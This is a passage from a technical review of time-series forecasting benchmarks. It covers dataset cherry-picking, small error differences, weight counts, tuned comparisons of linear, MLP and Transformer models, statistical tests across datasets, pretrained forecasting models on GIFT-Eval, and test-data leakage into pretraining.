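Researchers can make some forecasting models look best by reporting results on only a few of the datasets they tested. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured this effect by ranking 13 models, from simple seasonal repetition to Informer, on 13 datasets and then searching for the subset of datasets that most favored each model.

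Depending on which four datasets were chosen, a number the study describes as typical, 6 of the 13 models (46%) could appear to be the best, and 10 (77%) could appear in the top three. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13, so there are many chances for a set to favor even an inconsistent model. Informer ranked anywhere from first to last on single datasets, yet could look like the best model on a favorable selection of as many as five. ETS was the most consistent. Testing on six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of wrongly naming a model the best by about 40%.

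These figures show what selective reporting could achieve, not how often it happens. They also leave out PatchTST and the linear models of Zeng and colleagues. It is harder to choose datasets selectively in long-term forecasting, because nearly all papers use ETT, Electricity, Traffic and Weather, but these datasets may not represent other data.

Qiu and colleagues found that the standard datasets come mostly from traffic and electricity, and they tested models on 25 datasets from ten fields. On NASDAQ stock-market data, vector autoregression, a classical linear method that forecasts each variable from the past values of all of them, had an error of 0.462, compared with 0.522 for NLinear and 0.567 for PatchTST. On wind-power data, linear regression had an error of 0.583 and PatchTST 0.652. On influenza data, PatchTST had the lowest error, 0.835, and linear regression had an error of 4.856.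 The papers that introduced PatchTST, FEDformer and Crossformer included neither classical method in their comparisons.

### Small differences in average error

Even with the same datasets and settings, model rankings can depend on very small differences in error. In *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) ask what has improved when a model lowers the MSE by 0.003. Their example table lists three methods from 2025 on ETTm1. At a horizon of 96 steps, the MSEs are 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312, but the method with the lowest MSE has the highest MAE (0.354, against 0.349 and 0.351). At 720 steps, the same method leads by a wider margin on MSE and again has the highest MAE. The ranking therefore depends on how heavily the metric weights large errors.

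A difference of 0.003 can also be noise. When Moretti and colleagues trained each model with three random seeds, the standard deviation of Crossformer's MSE was 0.003 on Weather and 0.014 on Traffic. Dropping a batch of 512 changed PatchTST's error on ETTh2 by 0.072.

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto also object to averaging errors across windows, because a few windows with sudden jumps or outliers can dominate the average. A model that ignores a brief disturbance may also be more useful to a planner than one that follows it. They propose also judging forecasts by whether they preserve trends and seasonal patterns and whether they help with a decision, and examining errors window by window. They mainly argue about aims, and do not show that any of their proposed measures would reorder the models. A vague standard such as usefulness would also give researchers more room to choose the measure that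 suits them. Examining individual windows is easier to apply, and the hard final stretch of ETTh2 shows why it would help.

### Counting a model's weights

Since 2022, much of the case against forecasting Transformers has been about their size, and researchers have competed to match PatchTST with fewer weights. Ait Yahia and colleagues built each model from its official code, counted the weights and compared the counts with published figures. For FITS on Electricity with a 720-step window, one paper reports 462 weights and another 133,600, a factor of 289. The two papers used different horizons, but according to the code this explains a factor of less than 2. For SparseTSF at a horizon of 96 steps, the code gives 145 weights, while one paper reports 4,509.

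Some of the difference comes from counting conventions that papers leave unstated. FITS uses complex numbers, and a researcher can count each one as one weight or two. Other papers may have counted separate weights for every variable. The size of PhaseFormer, a small model with attention, is uncertain on the Traffic dataset because the paper reports about 1,200 weights, while the released scripts produce up to 276,000.

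These discrepancies do not change the broad ordering. Even at the highest plausible count, the smallest models have at least 75 times fewer weights than the Transformers. However, fewer weights do not always mean less computation. SSCNN has about 5,000 weights but needs more arithmetic than iTransformer, which has millions.

### A linear model with 900 weights

Ait Yahia and colleagues also tested how few weights a linear forecaster needs when all other settings are the same. They fitted every model exactly, without gradient descent, using 720 past steps as input. They subtracted the mean from every window, evaluated the models on all the test data, and used validation error to choose the strength of a penalty on large weights.

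The full linear model for a 720-step forecast has a table of 720 × 720 = 518,400 weights. The restricted one treats hourly data as a grid of 30 days by 24 hours. If x(i, j) is the value on past day i at hour j, the forecast for future day k at the same hour is

x̂(k, j) = Σ_i A(k, i) · x(i, j)

The same table A serves all 24 hours, so the model has only 30 × 30 = 900 weights. It predicts tomorrow's value at noon from earlier values at noon and ignores those at eleven. This is the main idea of SparseTSF, without its initial smoothing. The table compares both models with a forecast that repeats the last day, or the last value on Exchange:

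| MSE | Repetition | Restricted model (weights) | Full linear model (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, T = 720 | 0.655 | 0.426 (900) | 0.434 (518,400) |
| Electricity, T = 720 | 0.367 | 0.206 (900) | 0.203 (518,400) |
| Traffic, T = 720 | 1.185 | 0.451 (900) | 0.449 (518,400) |
| ETTh2, T = 96 | 0.391 | 0.293 (120) | 0.271 (69,120) |
| Weather, T = 96 | 0.317 | 0.214 (30) | 0.168 (69,120) |
| Exchange, T = 720 | 0.810 | 0.968 (900) | 0.916 (518,400) |

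At long horizons on hourly data, the restricted model stays within 1.5% of the full one and is slightly better on ETTh1. It is 8% worse on ETTh2 at 96 steps, where the most recent hours probably matter more. On Weather, which has a reading every 10 minutes, it is 27% worse. That comparison puts it at a disadvantage because the grid uses a cycle of 48 steps, or eight hours, which is not a natural period of the weather. With a cycle of two steps, the gap falls below 0.5%. On Exchange, neither model beats repetition.

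A second restriction limited the linear model to the slowest fluctuations in the ETTh1 window, which excluded the daily cycle, and its error at 720 steps was 0.71. Adding the daily cycle lowered the error to 0.51, and adding fluctuations at twice that frequency lowered it to 0.45. Much of what a model can learn from ETTh1 at this horizon is therefore a simple daily pattern, so an architecture with millions of weights has little room to improve on the linear model.

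### Equal windows for small models and Transformers

To compare small models with Transformers, Ait Yahia and colleagues turn to results that PhaseFormer's designers published in 2026. They ran every model with a window of 720 steps, using the official code for the baselines. TimeBase is a linear model that, like SparseTSF, shares its weights across the hours of the day:

| MSE, average of four horizons | TimeBase | SparseTSF | FITS | PatchTST | iTransformer | PhaseFormer |
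|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.404 | 0.406 | 0.419 | 0.420 | 0.453 | 0.403 |
| ETTh2 | 0.347 | 0.345 | 0.334 | 0.344 | 0.392 | 0.346 |
| ETTm1 | 0.356 | 0.362 | 0.359 | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.346 |
| ETTm2 | 0.250 | 0.252 | 0.285 | 0.251 | 0.278 | 0.250 |
| Weather | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.241 | 0.223 | 0.233 | 0.223 |
| Electricity | 0.167 | 0.168 | 0.172 | 0.169 | 0.165 | 0.160 |
| Traffic | 0.418 | 0.413 | 0.410 | 0.394 | 0.406 | 0.386 |

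On the four ETT datasets and Electricity, TimeBase and SparseTSF either beat PatchTST or come within 0.008 of its error. On Traffic, PatchTST's error is 4% to 6% lower than the three linear models'. PhaseFormer, which uses attention to exchange information between hours of the day, has a lower error still. However, its designers had more reason to tune it than the baselines, and the uncertainty about its size applies to Traffic.

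PatchTST's lead on Traffic is more informative, because nobody in this comparison had a stake in it and it agrees with the lead of about 5% over Toner and Darlow's exact linear model. In the experiment with 900 weights, sharing weights across the hours raised a linear model's error on Traffic by at most 2%, so the gap is mainly between linear and nonlinear models. PatchTST also forecasts each road sensor separately, so its lead cannot come from links between roads. iTransformer, which can use those links, has a higher error. The remaining explanation is that PatchTST can change how it weights the past depending on the input, through attention or through the small nonlinear networks that follow it, but these results are not enough to tell which.

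## Forecasting comparisons with every model tuned, 2025 to 2026

Forecasting models given the same look-back window can still be compared under unequal conditions, such as how much each model is tuned and whether it receives the date along with past values. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tuned linear models and current Transformers side by side, or swapped their parts one at a time. In the largest comparison, the linear model DLinear had a lower error than the Transformer PatchTST on 6 of 14 datasets, and the differences in the models' average ranks were not statistically significant. A second study gave all models the dates and a few weights specific to each series. PatchTST's error was then 6% lower than DLinear's on Electricity and 9% lower on Traffic. A convolutional network without attention achieved about half of that gain on Electricity and 90% of it on Traffic.

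### Forty tuning runs per model

*There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2025) compared DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer, the MLP-based TimeMixer, and TimeXer, a 2024 Transformer that can use outside variables. It used 14 datasets. Seven were the usual benchmarks, namely the four ETT sets, Electricity, Weather and Exchange. The other seven were longer series of health measurements, air quality, rainfall and pedestrian counts, with up to 3.8 million time steps. The comparison left out Traffic, the dataset where PatchTST had kept its clearest lead over linear models.

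Brigato and colleagues used an automated search to try 40 settings for each model on each dataset, varying the look-back window (96 to 720 steps), the learning rate, the number of layers and the size of the internal vectors. They then trained each model with three random seeds at four horizons. Each model probably used the same settings at all four horizons on a given dataset, because the total of more than 3,500 networks is consistent with one search per model and dataset (5 models × 14 datasets × 40 settings = 2,800 runs) plus 840 final runs.

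The appendix lists 384 combinations of settings for most models, but DLinear has only 16 because it has no layers or internal vectors to adjust. The same forty tries could therefore cover nearly all of DLinear's combinations but only about a tenth of a Transformer's.

The table gives the MSE for nine of the datasets, averaged over the four horizons and three runs:

| Dataset | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer | TimeMixer | TimeXer |
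|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.474 | 0.414 | 0.424 | 0.429 | 0.425 |
| ETTh2 | 0.485 | 0.379 | 0.378 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| ETTm2 | 0.151 | 0.156 | 0.166 | 0.162 | 0.168 |
| Electricity | 0.162 | 0.164 | 0.166 | 0.156 | 0.170 |
| Weather | 0.244 | 0.225 | 0.239 | 0.231 | 0.224 |
| Exchange | 0.775 | 0.738 | 0.700 | 33,705 | 0.697 |
| AustraliaRainfall | 0.838 | 0.855 | 0.849 | 0.853 | 0.847 |
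| KDDCup2018 (air quality) | 0.997 | 1.086 | 1.088 | 1.035 | 1.045 |
| MotorImagery (health) | 4.592 | 3.775 | 1.692 | 3.869 | 3.649 |

DLinear beats all four deep models on ETTm2, AustraliaRainfall and KDDCup2018, and loses to all four on ETTh1, ETTh2 and Weather. On most datasets, the four deep models are within a few percent of each other. TimeMixer's figure for Exchange comes from failed training. At 336 steps, its best run had an error of 1.578, but the three runs averaged 134,815.

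The search may not have found good settings for DLinear at long horizons. On ETTh1, PatchTST's error is almost the same as the 0.417 that Nie and colleagues reported, but DLinear's is 12% higher than the 0.423 in Zeng and colleagues' paper, which involved much less tuning. Nearly all of the gap comes from the forecasts at 336 steps (0.543 against 0.439) and 720 steps (0.561 against 0.472). The comparison therefore understates what a linear model can do on this dataset.

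### How the ranking changes

The size of the leader's advantage depends on which datasets are included. Averaged over all 14, iTransformer has an MSE of 0.570, 29% lower than DLinear's 0.797. Almost all of that lead comes from MotorImagery, whose errors are several times larger than those of most other datasets. Without MotorImagery, the averages are 0.483 and 0.505, a difference of 4%. TimeMixer's failed runs on Exchange raise its average over all 14 to 2,408.

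Ranking the models on each dataset and averaging the ranks avoids this problem, because a huge error counts no more than any other last place. But the order then depends on the error measure, and on whether a paper reports the average of three runs or the best one:

| Average rank among five models | MSE, average run | MSE, best run | MAE, average run | MAE, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 3.21 | 3.43 | 3.07 | 3.29 |
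| PatchTST | 2.93 | 2.71 | 3.14 | 3.07 |
| iTransformer | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.86 | 3.07 |
| TimeMixer | 3.00 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.64 |
| TimeXer | 2.93 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.93 |

PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeMixer each lead at least one column outright. PatchTST ranks first when models are compared by the MSE of their best run, but last when they are compared by the MAE of their average run.

Adding a model to a comparison can also change how the others rank. Brigato and colleagues built a sixth model, iPatch, to show how easily a new design can look like a winner. It cuts each variable's window into cycles, usually of one day. Attention first passes information between variables within a cycle, as in iTransformer, and then between the cycles of one variable, as in PatchTST. iPatch had a lower MSE than iTransformer on 11 of the 14 datasets. With iPatch included, iTransformer fell from a three-way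 tie for first by average MSE rank to a tie with DLinear for last.

Tuning only some of the models has a similar effect. On Weather at 96 steps, DLinear had an MSE of 0.198 with the settings that benchmarks commonly give every model, and 0.168 after tuning. That 15% reduction is larger than most gaps between models in the same study.

### Testing for differences across datasets

iPatch had the best average rank, 3.07, and the second-best average MSE and MAE. Many papers would present such results as a new state of the art. Brigato and colleagues instead asked how often six equally good models would produce ranks this uneven, using the Friedman test. The test ranks k models on each of N datasets and computes each model's average rank R_j. If the models are equally good, every average should be close to (k + 1)/2. The test statistic measures how far the averages are from that value:

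χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) · [ Σ R_j² − k(k + 1)²/4 ]

With N = 14 datasets and k = 6 models, the expected average rank is 3.5. The actual averages were 3.07 for iPatch, 3.43 for TimeXer, 3.50 for PatchTST, 3.57 for TimeMixer and 3.71 for both DLinear and iTransformer. Their squares sum to 73.79, compared with 73.5 if every average were 3.5. Multiplying the difference by the formula's factor of 4 gives a statistic of 1.14. Six equally good models would produce a larger value about 95% of the time. If one model came first on every dataset and the other five shared the remaining places evenly, the statistic would be 30.

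Brigato and colleagues compared pairs of models with the sign test, which counts only wins. Two equally good models should each win about 7 of the 14 datasets. DLinear won 6 against each of PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeMixer, and 7 against TimeXer. The only significant difference was between iPatch and iTransformer, where iPatch won 11 to 3, with a reported p-value of 0.05. They say the data can support the claim that iPatch improves on iTransformer, the model it was built from, but is not the best overall.

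Even this modest claim is borderline. A fair coin would give a split of 11 to 3 or wider, in either direction, 5.7% of the time. With 15 pairs to test, luck alone would produce about one such result, though the pair that matters most here is a model and its own modification. The test also counts all wins and losses equally, but some of iPatch's wins were tiny, such as 0.3779 against 0.3784 on ETTh2, while its loss on MotorImagery was large (2.135 against 1.692). Finally, the test treats the datasets as independent, although ETTm1 and ETTm2 record the same power transformers as ETTh1 and ETTh2 at shorter intervals.

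With only 14 datasets, the tests have little statistical power, so a non-significant result does not prove that the models are equal. A model that had the lower error on 70% of all such datasets would win 11 or more of 14 in only about 36% of studies. The tests justify rejecting claims that one of these models is the best in general, but they cannot rule out moderate differences.

The journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026), covers eight models instead of five, adding baselines from the most active families of architectures. The searches grew to about 5,000 trained networks, while the number of datasets and the conclusion stayed the same. The word "supervised" in the new title limits the claim to models trained for a particular forecasting task.

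### Dates and series-specific weights

Tuning makes a comparison of whole models fairer, but it cannot show which part of a model produces a gain. Moretti and colleagues therefore separately varied whether a model has some weights specific to each series, what it receives besides the past values, which kind of layer processes the past, and whether variables exchange information. They built a simple model that normalizes each window, adds the dates and a few learned numbers for each series, passes the result through an interchangeable layer, and ends with a linear output.

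With ordinary Transformer layers in that frame, and a window and horizon of 96 steps, they removed one input at a time:

| MSE of the Transformer | Electricity | Weather | Traffic | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and series-specific weights | 0.136 | 0.153 | 0.417 | 0.196 |
| Without dates | 0.155 | 0.161 | 0.479 | 0.206 |
| Without series-specific weights | 0.151 | 0.177 | 0.392 | 0.205 |

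(Solar records the output of 137 solar power plants every 10 minutes.)

Removing the dates raised the error by 5% to 15%. Removing the series-specific weights raised it by 5% to 16% on three datasets and lowered it by 6% on Traffic. Neither change alters the attention layers. Published comparisons often mix models that receive dates with models that do not. In the original code, iTransformer receives dates, while PatchTST, DLinear and Crossformer do not.

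On Traffic with 96 past steps, less than a full week, adding the dates lowered PatchTST's error from 0.383 to 0.355 and DLinear's from 0.648 to 0.609. PatchTST's lead was about 42% with or without the dates. With 336 past steps, dates for both models and tuned settings, the errors were 0.345 and 0.407, a lead of 15%. The window length therefore still affects this comparison more than the dates do.

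### Exchanging the layers inside one frame

Moretti and colleagues then tuned each model at a horizon of 96 steps and kept the settings for longer horizons. All models read 336 past steps, or 96 on Solar. The table gives the average MSE over horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. It includes two linear models that they fitted exactly, following Toner and Darlow:

| | Electricity | Weather | Traffic | Solar |
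|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.167 | 0.246 | 0.431 | 0.274 |
| Exact linear, one table for all series | 0.167 | 0.243 | 0.434 | 0.253 |
| Exact linear, one table per series | 0.162 | 0.222 | 0.450 | 0.254 |
| Frame with an MLP | 0.162 | 0.227 | 0.413 | 0.231 |
| Frame with convolutions | 0.161 | 0.231 | 0.394 | 0.227 |
| Frame with a Transformer | 0.160 | 0.231 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| TimeMixer | 0.162 | 0.226 | 0.409 | 0.230 |
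| PatchTST | 0.156 | 0.228 | 0.390 | 0.230 |

Inside the frame, the choice between an MLP, convolutions and attention changes the error by 1% to 2% on three datasets and by 6% on Traffic, which is generally less than the dates or the series-specific weights change it. But the two kinds of test are not fully comparable, because the earlier one used a 96-step window, which makes dates more useful, and did not retune the models.

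The largest gains over linear models come from nonlinear layers of any kind. On Traffic, the MLP's error is 4% lower than DLinear's, and convolutions and attention both lower it by about 9%. On Solar, all the nonlinear models are 9% to 10% better than the best linear model. On Electricity, PatchTST leads the next-best model by about 3%, which is the best evidence in the table for a particular Transformer, but the other Transformer has no such lead. Training PatchTST there takes 34 milliseconds per batch and 1.4 gigabytes of memory, compared with 28 milliseconds and 0.6 gigabytes for the MLP.

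They also replaced attention between variables, iTransformer's main feature, with a small network that processes each variable separately. At 96 steps, the error rose from 0.148 to 0.149 on Electricity, stayed at 0.171 on Weather, and fell from 0.393 to 0.390 on Traffic and from 0.208 to 0.194 on Solar. iTransformer's advantage on datasets with many variables therefore seems to come from other parts of its design.

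Some researchers argue that harder datasets and fair tuning would be enough to fix forecasting benchmarks. Moretti and colleagues agree that both are necessary, but say that a fair ranking of complete models still credits the whole design for a gain that may have come from one input. They propose that each paper publish a short form listing the window, the inputs, the preprocessing and any series-specific weights.

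### An encoder that does nothing

*CombinationTS* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) takes the same idea further by dividing a forecaster into five stages: a transformation of the input, an embedding that turns the input into tokens, an encoder that relates the tokens, a decoder that produces the forecast, and a step that undoes the input transformation. Attention belongs to the encoder. One tested encoder is the identity, which has no weights and passes the tokens on unchanged.

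They also score each part by its mean error over a randomly drawn set of conditions, instead of using fixed settings or each model's best result. The conditions cover training settings and the choice of the other parts, and every candidate is tested under the same set. The standard deviation shows how sensitive the part is to these conditions. Suppose an attention encoder has errors of 0.37, 0.40 and 0.46 under three conditions, and the identity has 0.38, 0.39 and 0.40. Attention has the lowest single error, but the identity has the lower mean, 0.39 against 0.41.

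On Weather, Electricity and the four ETT datasets, the identity often matched or beat Transformers and MLP-based encoders in both mean error and stability, provided that the embedding suited the data. A simple calculation shows what such a model is. iTransformer's embedding is linear, so it turns the window x into z = Ax + a. The output stage is also linear and computes x̂ = Bz + b. With nothing in between,

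x̂ = B(Ax + a) + b = (BA)x + (Ba + b),

which is one table of weights and a constant. The same holds for PatchTST's patches, whose embedding and output stage are also linear. With normalization around it, the result is close to RLinear, the normalized linear model from 2023. The identity result therefore largely repeats the finding that a well-prepared linear model is hard to beat on these six datasets, which again leave out Traffic.

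Averaging over random conditions also understates the performance of encoders that need careful tuning, because it measures what to expect from untuned settings. Wang and colleagues report the best error for each part as well, which helps to distinguish an encoder that needs tuning from one that performs poorly even when tuned.

Changing the input improved forecasts more reliably than using a more complex encoder. Learning a series' repeating cycles, as CycleNet does, gave consistent gains. Splitting a series into components helped only when later layers let the components interact; otherwise, it often made forecasts worse. Processing the data as frequencies lowered the mean error but did not make results more stable.

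### A hundred combinations of modules

In *TIMERECIPE*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2025) searched for better combinations of existing parts. They switched normalization and decomposition on or off, tried five ways of presenting the input, and used MLPs, Transformers or recurrent networks that work along time or across variables. The resulting 100-plus designs include those of PatchTST, iTransformer, DLinear, FITS, Autoformer and Informer. They ran over 10,000 experiments and averaged the results over four seeds.

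In 92 of 102 forecasting tasks, at least one combination beat the best published design, and the winners' errors were 5.4% lower on average. Zhao and colleagues take this as a reason to search the whole range of designs, but chance could produce a similar count. If 100 designs were equally good and six of them were published, one of the other 94 would come first in 94% of tasks. The best of the six would rank about 14th on average, since (100 + 1)/(6 + 1) ≈ 14.4. In the study, the best published design was on average 13.7 places behind the winner. The counts are approximate, but the published designs placed about as well as the same number of designs picked at random would have.

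A stricter test is to choose the design before seeing its results. Zhao and colleagues trained a model based on decision trees to predict a design's rank from the properties of the data, then applied it to a new series of unemployment figures. Two of its three suggestions had errors of 0.090 and 0.095, beating the 0.099 of PatchTST, the best published design on that series, while the third had an error of 0.131. The combination with the lowest error overall, 0.085, used patches with an MLP and no attention.

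### Which data favor attention

Zhao and colleagues also tested which dataset properties were associated with each part's success. Transformers did relatively well when the seasonal pattern was strong. With several variables, they also did well when the variables were closely correlated and the series rarely switched between regimes. Working along time instead of across variables helped when there were few variables, weak correlation and a shifting level. Some of the roughly 40 associations they list are probably due to chance, since they come from many separate tests at the 5% level. Two of the associations look contradictory, because decomposition helped with several variables when the level shifted little, but with a single variable when it shifted a lot.

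Brigato and colleagues found no such rule for correlated variables. The share of a dataset's variation that follows one common pattern did not predict whether iTransformer, which relates variables to each other, would beat PatchTST, which does not. MotorImagery has the weakest common pattern of the 14 datasets, yet the models that relate variables do best on it by far. At 96 steps, the MSE was 0.424 for iPatch and 0.472 for iTransformer, against 2.05 for PatchTST and 2.73 for DLinear. Its 64 variables may carry information about each other without moving together, which the measure may miss. The study did not remove the attention between variables from these models, so other parts of their design may have contributed.

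The same study questioned the advice from Qiu and colleagues and the BasicTS+ benchmark to use Transformers for series with a clear pattern and linear models for those without one. At 96 steps, PatchTST had a lower error than DLinear both on pedestrian counts, which have a strong daily cycle (0.220 against 0.239), and on exchange rates, which have none (0.095 against 0.096). The exchange-rate result is weak evidence about either model, because repeating the last rate gives an error of 0.081.

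Results on the Solar dataset give some support for attention between variables. Crossformer, which uses it, had errors of 0.166 to 0.184 at 96 steps across the experiments by Moretti and colleagues, while the best model that forecasts each plant separately had an error of 0.189. Nearby solar plants share the same weather, so a link between them is plausible. But iTransformer did better on the same data when its attention between variables was removed.

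The results depend more clearly on whether a dataset's variables resemble each other. The variables in Weather are different measurements, such as temperature and pressure, and an exact linear model with a separate table for each had the lowest MSE at all four horizons, though not the lowest MAE (0.209 at 96 steps, against 0.195 for PatchTST). The road sensors in Traffic behave alike, and the shared nonlinear models did best there. Separate tables raised the linear model's error on Traffic from 0.434 to 0.450, probably because each table had less data to learn from.

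### The 2022 verdict against tuned models

The 2022 finding by Zeng and colleagues, that one-layer linear models forecast more accurately than Transformers, no longer holds for tuned, current models. PatchTST had a lower error than DLinear on five of the seven standard datasets in Brigato and colleagues' study and on all four in Moretti and colleagues' study. Some of these wins reflect a weak linear baseline. DLinear was badly tuned on ETTh1, and exact linear models did better than it on Electricity and Weather.

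In the second study, PatchTST's average error was 4% lower than the best linear model's on Electricity, 9% lower on Traffic and Solar, and 3% higher on Weather. Choosing the linear model for each dataset by its test error slightly favors the linear models, so PatchTST's true advantage may be a little larger.

Zeng and colleagues also concluded that attention is unnecessary on these benchmarks, and the evidence for that has held up better. On Weather and Solar, an MLP or a convolutional network did as well as PatchTST, and on Traffic the convolutional network came within 1%. On Electricity, PatchTST led both by about 3%. The 2022 comparison set Transformers against linear models and left out convolutional networks and MLPs, so it could not separate the benefit of attention from that of nonlinear layers in general.

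## Pretrained forecasting models against simple baselines, 2024 to 2026

Most of the models compared so far were trained and tested on the same dataset. Since about 2023, researchers have also claimed that a large network pretrained on many thousands of series can forecast a new series from its recent values without training on it, which they call zero-shot forecasting. When such a model beats a linear one, the cause may be attention, the pretraining data or the amount of training, as in the vision comparisons where pretraining mattered more than architecture. By 2026 the best pretrained models had much smaller errors than classical statistical methods. But some pretrained models without attention also ranked near the top, and test data had leaked into the pretraining of several others.

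### Language models as forecasters

Some researchers reused models pretrained on text, hoping that skill with sequences of words would carry over to sequences of numbers. Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested three such methods. Time-LLM passes patches of the series through the language model LLaMA, whose weights stay frozen. OneFitsAll and CALF use the smaller GPT-2 and train a few of its parts. Tan and colleagues removed the language model from each method, or put a single attention layer or a single Transformer block in its place, and trained what was left. The table gives the MSE on three of their 13 datasets, averaged over the horizons:

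| MSE | With language model | Nothing in its place | One attention layer | One Transformer block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM, ETTh1 | 0.417 | 0.405 | 0.422 | 0.429 |
| Time-LLM, Electricity | 0.164 | 0.171 | 0.167 | 0.161 |
| Time-LLM, Traffic | 0.421 | 0.428 | 0.416 | 0.416 |
| OneFitsAll, ETTh1 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.465 | 0.525 |
| OneFitsAll, Electricity | 0.169 | 0.165 | 0.162 | 0.157 |
| OneFitsAll, Traffic | 0.420 | 0.439 | 0.415 | 0.409 |
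| CALF, ETTh1 | 0.431 | 0.436 | 0.428 | 0.430 |
| CALF, Electricity | 0.175 | 0.174 | 0.175 | 0.172 |
| CALF, Traffic | 0.443 | 0.439 | 0.430 | 0.426 |

Across 13 datasets and two error measures, at least one of the three simpler versions beat Time-LLM in 26 of 26 comparisons, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. This count favors the simpler versions because only one of the three has to win. If all four versions were equally good, one of the three would come first about 19 or 20 times in 26, which is what happened with OneFitsAll. The counts show that removing the language model did not make forecasts worse, but they are weaker evidence that removing it made them better.

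When Tan and colleagues reran Time-LLM, its MSE was higher than the Time-LLM paper had reported on all eight of that paper's datasets, by 2% to 9% on seven and by 41% on the influenza data. The published scores would beat the best simpler version on six of the eight. The rerun is still the fairer comparison, because all four versions ran in the same code.

Time-LLM and OneFitsAll take much longer to train than their simpler versions. On the Weather dataset, forecasting 96 steps ahead, Time-LLM has 6.6 billion weights and took 3,003 minutes to train, while its simpler versions have 0.2 to 0.3 million and took about 2 minutes. OneFitsAll took 152 minutes, and its simpler versions took 16 to 24. Tan and colleagues also trained CALF's language model, GPT-2, from random weights. Of the four versions of CALF they compared, this one had the lowest error in 8 of 16 comparisons and the original in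 3, so what GPT-2 had learned from text contributed little.

### GIFT-Eval and its baselines

Chronos (Amazon), TimesFM (Google) and Moirai (Salesforce) are Transformers pretrained on time series instead of text, so the experiments with language models do not apply to them. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) compared them with older methods on 97 tasks, each combining a dataset, a sampling frequency and a horizon. The 23 datasets cover fields from retail sales to health care. The main measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a model's whole predicted range of outcomes with what happened. Each score is divided by that of a baseline forecast that repeats the last seasonal cycle, so the baseline scores 1 and lower is better.

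The baselines include five statistical methods, three of which (AutoARIMA, AutoETS and AutoTheta) choose their own settings. Eight neural models, among them PatchTST, iTransformer and DLinear, trained separately on each dataset. Aksu and colleagues ran an extensive search over the settings of each neural model and used the last stretch of the training data for validation. The table gives average ranks among all 21 entries:

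| Average rank by CRPS | All 97 tasks | Short horizons | Long horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 5.72 | 6.87 | 4.43 |
| Moirai, large | 5.99 | 5.40 | 6.76 |
| iTransformer | 6.37 | 7.49 | 5.19 |
| Chronos, large | 8.31 | 6.27 | 11.05 |
| TimesFM | 8.55 | 6.64 | 11.29 |
| AutoARIMA | 13.15 | 11.87 | 15.10 |
| Repeat the last cycle | 16.64 | 16.75 | 16.86 |

In 2024, a tuned PatchTST did slightly better than the best pretrained model, with a CRPS of 0.563 against 0.593 for the large Moirai. AutoARIMA scored 0.811. The result is fairly robust because the conditions favored the pretrained models. Some of the test data had been in the pretraining sets of Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai, and the benchmark's designers work for Salesforce, which makes Moirai. Chronos and TimesFM did well at short horizons but badly at long ones, which Aksu and colleagues attribute to the errors that build up in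 iterated forecasting.

DLinear, the only linear model among these baselines, did not come first or second on any of the 97 tasks. GIFT-Eval did not include a linear model with normalization and exact weights, the kind that had come close to PatchTST on the standard datasets.

### The lead in 2026

Newer pretrained models have beaten PatchTST's 2024 score. A rerun published by Towards Data Science reproduced the reported GIFT-Eval results of t0-alpha, a Transformer with 102 million weights, including a CRPS of 0.494. That is 12% below PatchTST's 2024 score and 39% below AutoARIMA's. These margins are approximate because at least one of the benchmark's measures has changed since then.

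The *BOOM leaderboard*, which ranks forecasting models on data from monitoring computer systems, shows a similar gap. Toto, a pretrained Transformer from the monitoring company Datadog, has a scaled absolute error of 0.617, compared with 0.824 for AutoARIMA. But Datadog also built the benchmark, and two other pretrained models, Timer and Time-MoE, beat AutoARIMA by only 2% to 3% on that measure. The leaderboard includes no linear models and no neural models trained on the benchmark's data, so it doesn't measure how much pretraining improves on ordinary training.

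Attention does not seem to be necessary for a high rank. TiRex, which builds on a modern form of the LSTM, is smaller than t0-alpha and slightly more accurate on GIFT-Eval, according to the same rerun. IBM Research reports that its state-space model, FlowState-r1.1, ranked first for point forecasts at its release among replicable zero-shot models without data leakage. IBM's best model for predicting a range of outcomes, PatchTST-FM-r1, is a Transformer. These rankings do not separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining data, because each company chose its own data and none trained both an attention model and a recurrent model on the same collection.

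The top entry in July 2026, Racine.ai's *RacineCast-1* (2026), complicates the comparison further. It is a fixed weighted average of forecasts from TiRex-2, Chronos-2 and two versions of Toto 2.0, so it mixes Transformers with a model that has no attention. Racine.ai chose 28 such combinations before scoring any of them and published one. If the company picked it by its benchmark score, part of its lead is luck, for the same reason that the best of many random seeds beats a typical one.

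### Leakage from the pretraining data

A model trained on one dataset can be tested fairly on a later part of that dataset. But a pretrained model may already have been trained on the later part, because the same public datasets circulate under several names. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced 401 datasets through the papers on 22 pretrained models. All but 6% of the datasets had been used to train at least one of the models. The pretraining data for Lag-Llama includes ETTh1, for example, and the Electricity dataset appears in different collections as "Electricity", "ECL" and "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014".

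Leakage can also happen when the model has never seen the test series. Training on the German stock index through the end of 2020, for example, gives a model rough information about what happened to American shares that March. Meyer and colleagues tested this by training a small Transformer on each of two nearly identical collections of 484 series, seven of them stock indices. The stock data ended in December 2019 in one collection and in December 2020 in the other. Neither contained the American S&P 500, which the models then had to forecast through the pandemic crash.

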